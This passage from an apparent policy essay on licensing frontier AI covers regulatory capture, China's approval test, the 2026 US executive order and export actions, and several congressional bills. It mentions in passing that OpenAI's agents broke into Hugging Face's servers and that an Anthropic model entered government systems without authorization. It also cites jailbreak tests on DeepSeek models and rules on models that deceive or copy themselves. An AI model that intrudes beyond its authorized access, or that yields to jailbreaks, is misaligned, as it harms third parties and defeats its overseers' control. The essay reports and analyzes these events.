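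Howard worried much less about the possibility that AI would be merely a valuable technology. Some regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates, would then be "a shame, but we can live with it."

### Evidence from drugs and licensed occupations

Guha and colleagues looked at industries that already require approval. They cite a study that estimated the median cost of bringing a new drug or biological product to market at $1.141 billion, based on 63 of the 355 that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. Another study, of high-risk medical devices approved between 2001 and 2018, found that only established companies offered meaningful competition for new kinds of device.

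The $1.141 billion drug figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it estimates the whole investment in research and development and does not show how much of that is due to the FDA. Finding a useful drug would be expensive even if nobody had to approve it. The device study fits the critics' case better, but established companies also have factories, patents and relationships with hospitals, which would help them without any approval process.

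Guha and colleagues also considered occupational licenses, which resemble the Warren-Graham plan because they cover whoever does the work rather than each product. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations and that unlicensed workers earn less than licensed workers with similar education and experience. Other studies disagree about the effects on wages and jobs. Some health care research found that service improved after states began requiring licenses, while other research suggests that each further tightening of the requirements improves quality less.

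Licensing has also served to exclude people. By one historical account, license requirements in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, greatly reduced the number of Black Americans in those fields. Another study linked lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health care occupations. Guha and colleagues wrote that licensing systems are especially open to this kind of influence. They thought such influence would be particularly worrying in AI, because licensing might put the most advanced models out of most people's reach.

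These comparisons support the claim that licensing can reduce competition, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would do so in AI. A license requirement can keep out a plumber who otherwise needs only a van and some tools. A company that wants to train a frontier model must first raise a great deal of money, so the license may be a small part of the barrier to entry.

### Exempting small developers

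Supporters of licensing, including Altman, answered the worry about small firms by proposing to license only the largest models. An economist at an American think tank made a related point in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts. The economist argued that the idea that companies use regulation to keep rivals out "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." A $5 million application would add only half a percent to the cost of such a run.

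This is a good answer for a company that builds an app or fine-tunes someone else's model. It is a weaker answer for a challenger, which would lose its exemption as soon as its models were large enough to compete with the leaders'. The exemption also covers fewer companies if the compute threshold stays fixed, as Europe's did, while training gets cheaper.

Lawmakers could protect challengers with a revenue test like California's, but then a startup with a dangerous model would not need a license. A government has to accept either some loss of competition or some dangerous models that nobody has reviewed. That choice gets harder as small companies get better at training models cheaply.

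### Relying on a few models

Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that concentration would affect safety as well as prices. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that if only a few companies can build leading models, everyone else's products will depend on the same ones. They noted that thousands of apps already ran on GPT-3.5, so an attacker who found a way to manipulate that model could use it against all of them.

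Shared models also spread the same mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is software that screens job applications. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, each using a different program that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject this person is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five employers use the same program and it judges the application the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 5. The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but with a single program they all fall on the same people, who may then find no work.

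Kapoor and Narayanan also worried about speech. A few companies would decide what most chatbots may discuss, and the opinions those chatbots express could influence the views of a great many users. As a remedy, they wanted a varied group of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and evaluate leading models.

The point about shared mistakes is sound, but it supports only part of the case against licensing. Thousands of developers chose GPT-3.5 when no license existed, so the market can produce dependence on one model by itself. An employer doesn't need a frontier model to sort job applications, and a license limited to frontier models would leave plenty of others to choose from. The objection is much stronger against a broad non-proliferation policy that also restricts ordinary models. Dependence on one supplier also has a security advantage, because a company that runs its model on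 its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while each user of an open-weight model has to install the fix.

### Whether a rule can be both unenforceable and stifling

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that governments could not enforce licensing and that licensing would concentrate the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noticed in 2023 that critics often made these two claims together, although it is hard for both to be true. A rule that developers can ignore does not protect anyone from competition. Mowshowitz allowed for one bad outcome in which the rule holds other developers back, but not enough.

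That outcome is close to what the critics feared, because licensing would mainly drive out developers who obey the law. Suppose that 100 groups could train a dangerous model and five of them would break the law to do so. If a license requirement leads 60 of the other 95 to give up, 40 groups remain. Competition has fallen a great deal, but the 40 include all five lawbreakers, who now make up an eighth of the total instead of a twentieth. A reader who replied to Mowshowitz compared this to American controls on opiates, which probably reduced consumption but pushed many people to buy from illegal sellers.

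A law-abiding developer can still have its model stolen or fail to notice a dangerous ability. Losing the 60 groups that gave up could therefore reduce those risks, even if it does nothing about criminals.

Both of the critics' claims can therefore be true at once, but the more developers escape the license, the less it can concentrate the industry. The evidence on enforcement suggests that an American license would bind companies in the United States but miss many foreign ones. If foreign developers publish their models, Americans can download them, and the licensed companies will not have the market to themselves. Customers would depend on a few licensed models only if the government also banned the use of unlicensed ones, or if banks and hospitals avoided unlicensed models for fear of legal trouble.

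### The accusations of 2023

Most of the best-known attacks on the companies' motives came in the fall of 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, called AI licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Ng said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction." Business Insider reported that Ng had accused the companies of lying about some of the risks.

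Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported. But in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" that led companies to think only they could develop AI safely, a belief they could hold sincerely.

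The accusers had interests of their own. Meta published its models, and LeCun feared that the rules these executives wanted would end open-source AI. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, had also attacked regulatory capture in AI that September (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). Venture capital firms profit from investing in young companies, which are the most likely to suffer from barriers to entry. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of accusations that seem to serve the accuser's business, and cited LeCun among their examples.

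Hassabis denied the charge two days after LeCun made it. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and said DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He listed the risks as near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable AI under control. He wanted to start discussing them early rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening."

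It is easier to check whether the companies invented these dangers than whether any executive was sincere. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI models, has measured models' ability to break into simulated computer networks. OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's servers in 2026. Controlled studies disagree about how much models help with biological weapons, but they were testing a real possibility. There is no similar evidence for the claim that AI could cause human extinction, which was Ng's main target. However, university scientists with no AI company to protect signed the May 2023 extinction statement along with the executives.

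### How the academic critics mixed the arguments

The academic case against licensing was mostly about whether licensing could work, but it sometimes addressed motives too. Kapoor and Narayanan list regulatory capture among the risks that licensing would worsen, and write that the lobbying for licenses "can be seen as regulatory capture." They warn that if the lobbying succeeded, AI companies would have even more power in policy debates and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders instead of answering them.

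The charge of capture was premature by the definition that Wei and colleagues use. They count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest, so lobbying alone is not enough. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

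Howard wrote that many of the July paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organizations funded by those companies' investors. Six of the 24 authors listed OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. These ties are a good reason to read the paper carefully, but they are not an error in it, and Howard's arguments about theft, concentration and open models would be just as strong if all the authors had worked at universities. He was also more generous about motives than his remark about connections suggests. Many people found it strange that OpenAI and Anthropic warned of extinction while building the technology, but Howard saw no conflict, because their leaders had explained that they needed access to the best models to study the risks.

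Anderljung, who worked at a research organization and not at an AI company, replied to some of the paper's readers online soon after it appeared. He took a firmer position than the paper, saying he thought governments would need something like licensing or advance approval before a model is deployed, and ideally before particularly risky models are trained. He explained that papers with many authors often end up with weaker recommendations, and he thought the breadth of the coalition justified this. He also thought it could be counterproductive for industry to call loudly for burdensome rules, because people might assume it had ulterior motives.

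Another of the paper's lead authors later agreed that it should have said more about the concentration of power. This author rejected the suggestion that the group did not care about it, and noted that two of the lead authors had worked on an earlier paper about the danger of advanced AI giving too much power to too few people. The July paper had briefly warned that licensing could strengthen established companies.

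### What the companies did afterward

If the companies wanted licenses to keep out rivals, they should have wanted them more as rivals got closer. By May 2025 DeepSeek had shown that a newcomer could match leading models for much less money. Altman testified again that month, before the Senate Commerce Committee, and its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would be. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous", according to the transcript in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Brad Smith of Microsoft, which had proposed licenses for models and data centers in 2023, agreed. He said that lawmakers should be very careful about approval requirements, "including at state levels", because they would slow innovation.

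Cruz had invited that answer with his question. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that some policy was good, but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. In 2023 he had wanted licenses only for future models much more powerful than those of the day, so opposing approval for the models of 2025 would have been consistent with his earlier position. But in 2025 he made no exception for much more powerful future models.

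Senators also wanted to hear about different things, safety in 2023 and competition with China in 2025. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of the time, which would explain his testimony at both hearings.

The reversal fits neither account of Altman's motives well. Someone trying to keep out cheaper rivals would have had more reason to support licensing in 2025 than in 2023. Someone who believed that public safety required licenses would probably have kept asking for them, unless he had found a better method. Altman may have gained goodwill by asking in 2023 without ever expecting Congress to act, but nothing he said in public shows this.

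The companies' behavior over state laws fits a different worry, that they would use their influence to get weak rules or none. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had this fear, and only three talked about companies using regulation to affect competition. The researchers also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, saying that the federal government should make such rules, although the bill demanded less than the licenses Altman had requested. Anthropic took a milder position, writing that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but concluding that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

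Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, use Anthropic's remark as an example of how companies can use safety research to hold off binding rules. OpenAI had likewise told the government in 2023 that it should concentrate on improving "nascent" methods of evaluation. Yew and Judge argue that the companies' safety methods can also direct regulators toward voluntary standards, which leave the companies in control, but they do not claim that the methods fail.

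### Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would let a developer release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court to block it, whereas a license would make the developer wait for approval. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

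The draft would require outside evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk, but evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim praised its provisions on companies' security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

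Hashim concludes that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety. This is plausible, but he also describes Anthropic as a company that the executive branch had singled out and that now wanted to protect itself. It might sincerely fear both dangerous models and a government that could block a model for political reasons. If so, a court hearing would be a natural safeguard, though an evenhanded bill would also have required the judge to consider the danger of releasing the model. The draft bill is good evidence that Anthropic did not want a licensing agency in 2026, but not that it had been pretending to worry about catastrophe.

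### New calls for limits in 2026

Other executives were asking for more oversight by then. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led AI standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees US stockbrokers. He had spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI companies, and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His position had changed less than Altman's, since he had also called for early action in 2023. But a body like FINRA would give the companies more opportunity to shape the rules than a government agency would, so Hassabis's plan raises LeCun's question again.

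Altman returned to the subject on 30 November, when he and Brockman called for developers to agree on limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites the need to keep people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit its capabilities relative to people's.

A common limit would be a strange way to keep out competitors, because the leading company would have to stop first and the others could catch up while it waited. The leaders might still gain, because they would no longer have to outspend one another to stay ahead. A developer that broke the agreement would gain even more, so someone would need to check that every company was keeping to it. The proposal makes it harder to believe that Altman's warnings in 2023 were only a way to get licenses, since he repeated them after he had stopped asking for licenses. But OpenAI loses very little by calling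 for an agreement until it signs one and gives something up.

### What motives can and cannot show

The practical objections to licensing do not depend on whether Altman or other executives were sincere. Whatever their motives, officials would still need a way to identify dangerous models, a test with a pass mark, and a way to find developers who never applied. A selfish proposal can also benefit the public. An established company may want the government to shut out careless rivals because it would profit, but the public would still be safer if those rivals really were careless.

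Judging policies by who supports them would also count against the critics' own proposals. Some experts in the study by Wei and colleagues said that companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models, which is close to what Howard recommended. Guha and colleagues argued, as Anthropic did, that the science of testing was immature, and the merit of that argument does not depend on whether a company or a law professor makes it.

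Motives matter when officials have to rely on a company's word. A developer knows more than the government about what its model can do and what a safety test would cost, and it can choose which facts to share. One former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know them best. Industry also hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Wei and colleagues therefore recommended building technical expertise inside government and finding funding for AI research that is independent of the industry. A licensing agency would need both, as would an office that only collected incident reports.

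## Government approval of models in practice: China since 2023 and the United States in 2026

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed official approval before opening a chatbot to the public. In 2026 the Trump administration also began to influence when American developers released their most capable models, and to whom. China tests mostly for forbidden content, while the American system is a mixture of voluntary agreements, private requests and one use of export-control law. Neither system is the license that Altman requested or that Anderljung and colleagues described, but officials in both countries have faced practical problems that the critics raised in 2023.

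### Which services need approval in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice, that phrase covers ordinary chatbots.

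China's filing process works as a deployment license, although the Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, normally means putting something on record, which sounds like registration. Companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they open a chatbot to everyone. Baidu, for example, introduced Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval.

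The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, had a wider scope than the final version, which exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer therefore needs no permission under these rules to train a model. A company that builds an app by connecting to an already approved model can usually complete a shorter registration with the provincial authorities.

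This scope is fairly easy to apply because it does not depend on how dangerous a model is. A weak chatbot needs approval if the public can use it, while a much more capable model that only a company's own staff use does not. China therefore avoided the argument over compute thresholds, but its rule does not cover internal use, which led to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

### The Chinese test

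A technical document, TC260-003, sets out the details of the assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee published it in February 2024. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern what the document calls core socialist values, and include violence, obscenity and calls to overthrow the state. Nine are kinds of discrimination, seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy, and five are commercial offenses such as leaking trade secrets. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice.

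| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
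| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

Some questions in the last row are about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all discussion of politics. A national standard replaced the 2024 document in November 2025 but kept its basic approach.

The company does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. It then sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there try the service themselves before the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials had been testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions.

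The CAC counted 64 services that had passed by the end of 2023, 302 by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. That is about one approval a day in 2025, excluding apps that needed only the shorter registration. The CAC publishes the names of services that pass but not the number that fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

The Measures set no deadline for a decision. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. Waiting that long for every new version would be hard on developers who update their models every few weeks. On the question Guha and colleagues raised about updates, China trusts the developer. The 2024 document tells companies to organize another assessment themselves after an important update, which mostly avoids repeated waits.

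### Why the Chinese test is easier to write

Guha and colleagues doubted that officials could write a safety test for a model with no fixed task. China wrote one because the CAC cares mainly about what a model's answers contain. An examiner can mark a call to overthrow the government as forbidden without knowing who asked for it or why. To judge a phishing email, the examiner would have to know what the sender planned to do with it.

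The pass marks also make sense for censorship but would be too lenient for catastrophic risk. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and the authorities can deal with the occasional offensive answer afterward. A regulator trying to prevent a biological attack could not accept a model that gave useful instructions for one in a tenth of its answers.

The 2024 document mentions the dangers that worried supporters of licensing. It tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test questions or pass marks for these dangers.

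A Chinese developer can therefore pass the test with a model that criminals can easily misuse. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI is part of a rival government, and it tested downloaded weights without the filters on DeepSeek's own service. Still, Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar weakness when it tested the later V4-Pro on hacking tasks.

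### Enforcement in China

The Chinese authorities are good at finding unapproved services because they already control much of the internet for other reasons. They can block foreign websites, and app stores remove products at their request. Apple took more than 100 AI apps off its Chinese store shortly before the Measures took effect. Many companies evidently ignored the rules, since the CAC said that officials had acted against more than 3,500 AI products for various violations in a campaign that began in April 2025.

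China's record partly contradicts and partly supports Howard's warning that controls on AI would require broad surveillance. China enforces its rule without inspecting training runs, because a service has to advertise to attract millions of users. But enforcement relies on a system of internet control that the critics would not want other countries to build. The rule also does not cover a developer who trains a model in secret and never offers it to the public.

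The rules treat open-weight models lightly because publishing weights does not count as offering a service. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have put many of their models online for anyone to download. A company needs approval to turn one of these models into a public chatbot in China, but someone running the same model on a private computer does not, and neither does a company using it abroad.

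China treats foreign services more strictly. The CAC can have them blocked if they break the rules, and under the 2024 document, companies were to build public services only on foundation models that had completed the filing. In practice, this kept American models out of approved Chinese chatbots. These restrictions are a way to control what people in China read, and they do little to limit worldwide access to dangerous models.

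### Trump's executive order

President Trump had returned to office promising to free AI developers from regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking ability. By May the White House had drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity and invited the leaders of five companies to watch Trump sign it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls stopped the order, even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority.

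Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called it a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

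- The government develops a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
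- The government and the developer together choose partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of important infrastructure.

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because general release usually comes after the partners' early access. The draft had allowed 90 days. Just Security notes that the signed version also added a clause saying nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or approval requirement for new models.

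Some opponents of regulation did not believe the clause. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a critic who thought the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". The critic also objected to classifying the details, arguing that the public and the companies' employees had a right to know how the process worked.

The order is closer to the "adaptation buffer" that Toner had recommended than to the plans of 2023. Its main purpose is to let hospitals, banks and utilities fix their software before attackers get comparable models. A delay of a month or two helps with that and is shorter than most estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up.

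### The government takes Fable offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the government acted on a national security concern that it did not disclose at the time and that was later described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

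Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that the department had used a private "is-informed" letter. With such a letter, officials can tell one company that it needs an export license for a particular product without writing a general rule. Schneider adds that a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, and a concern about a jailbreak apparently prompted the move.

More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to restore access (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*). They cited international competition and the need to fix weaknesses in computer networks, which the models could help find. On 26 June the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions entirely.

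For those 18 days, Anthropic needed the government's permission to give foreigners access to its models. The promise in Trump's order did not prevent this, because it applied only to its own section of the order and the Commerce Department was using its powers over exports. The episode also shows how quickly a government can stop a large domestic company from offering a model that runs on its own servers. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, nobody could have recalled the model in a few hours.

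### OpenAI's limited release

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to release the model generally as fast as it could. On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

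CNBC reported in July that the White House was deciding who would get access to new models. The administration denied that it approves releases. Both statements can be true in a narrow sense, since a company may be legally free to release a model but prefer not to defy the president, particularly if it has just seen the government take a competitor's products offline, as OpenAI had.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, made the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. He argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the administration's steps together created such a system, though no single step did. In his view, the administration was choosing which standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. The center often opposes Trump, but some of the president's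 usual allies had made the same complaint about the order.

Conner is persuasive about the pressure on companies but less persuasive about the label. If OpenAI had refused the request about GPT-5.6, it would not have broken any known law, whereas operating without a license is illegal by definition. The government would first have had to send OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. A company's lawyers might see little practical difference, but a new company might not know it was supposed to ask.

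### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for covered models in early August and, according to CBS News, was still keeping it secret on 10 September. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly excludes open models that developers have already released.

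In October, Conner returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, asking which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has since tested Mythos 5.2, so the framework does not seem to rule out such sharing completely.

Five Democratic senators had asked the administration in August what standards it uses to decide that a model is a security risk and what legal authority it has to restrict one. Without those answers, a developer cannot tell whether a refusal would be lawful or how to challenge it.

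On 30 September the White House announced a separate agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised independent audits and strong internal controls, commitments that were described as "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Breaking a moral commitment carries no legal penalty, but the government has other ways to put pressure on a company that does so.

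It is less certain whether companies must report incidents. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) says the administration made such reports mandatory on 9 October, after an Anthropic model had entered government systems without authorization. The article mentions no penalty for failing to report, and a single news site is weak evidence for a new legal duty.

### How the American system answers the critics

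The NSA's threshold depends on a model's capabilities. Altman preferred this kind of threshold in 2023, while Bommasani thought officials could not yet measure capabilities. Testing a finished model is easier than predicting the capabilities of an untrained one. But the order covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens. Guha and colleagues described this kind of regulatory mismatch.

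The test is classified, so outsiders cannot judge it or check whether the government treats two companies alike. The advantage of secrecy is that developers cannot train a model to do well on questions they have never seen. Bailey (2026) wrote in July, in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, that the country could not reliably measure the dangers of frontier models, had not decided how to respond to them, and lacked an institution designed for either job. The NSA's experts can probably measure hacking ability better than Bailey suggests, but the complaint about process is hard to answer while the framework remains secret.

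Lack of capacity has not obviously slowed releases. Anthropic alone released at least three models in ten weeks that autumn, which would have been impossible with FDA-style waits. However, the public does not know which of these models the government reviewed, for how long, or how thoroughly, so fast approval could mean that the reviewers are efficient or that they do very little.

Compliance has been better than the critics would have expected, at least among companies whose behavior is public. Anthropic obeyed an order within hours, and OpenAI accepted a request. Both are large American companies with closed models, so they were the easiest to control. The critics mainly doubted that licensing could control developers who hide, work abroad or publish their weights.

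The framework does nothing about those developers. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese families of open models. Officials have considered other measures, such as making American companies that host Chinese models accept liability for security breaches, or using a trade blacklist to cut off access. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with open models, but only if applied at the right points in the supply chain.

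Controls on American closed models might help Chinese developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in Biden's White House, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. The senators worried that customers would move to Chinese models that seemed cheaper and more predictable. A customer in Canada who lost access to Fable 5 in June had good reason to consider switching, although 18 days is too short to show whether many did.

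Conner's greatest fear was political abuse. With no public rules, he wrote, a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a new model, or delay a company's release while approving its competitor's. He did not claim that either had happened. Howard warned in 2023 that whoever controlled licenses could become extremely powerful, but he was thinking of a licensing board. An informal system gives that power to the president's staff, with fewer chances for a court or Congress to intervene.

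### Three bills in Congress

Conner wanted the government to keep this power. He asked Congress to write a law that would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to reverse the decision. By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, but none had become law.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat,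 introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need approval before release? | Yes | No general approval, but the model must meet federal standards | No |
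| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who tests the models? | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations |
| Republican sponsor | None | One | None |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would still change a good deal, because developers would know they had to apply and the regulator would have authority from Congress.

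The difference between requiring approval and allowing a block matters most when officials are short of time. A shortage of staff would cause delays under the MONITOR Act, because a model that needs approval cannot be released until someone has reviewed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model would go on sale unless officials blocked it, so the same shortage could let a dangerous one through.

The proposals also differ on who should do the testing. Independent organizations would resemble the auditors, themselves subject to oversight, that the Stanford group recommended, and the government would not have to hire as many specialists. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on another plan for testing before release, points out that private evaluators would have to build their industry from scratch. It suggests that government testing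 could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. It adds that a testing requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach while the number of developers stays small. Its evaluators would also test models before a company uses them internally, so they might have examined the safeguards around OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face. Like MONITOR's and FRONTIER's outside testers, they would have no agreed pass mark for most severe dangers.

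The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in other ways. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to build them, and could require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. None of the main licensing proposals of 2023 included such a power.

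The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials would therefore rely more on their own judgment in each case to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to block, which is one of the faults senators found in the administration's present system.

All three proposals would let states keep stronger laws of their own. That was far from certain in September, when Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious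 and immediate danger.

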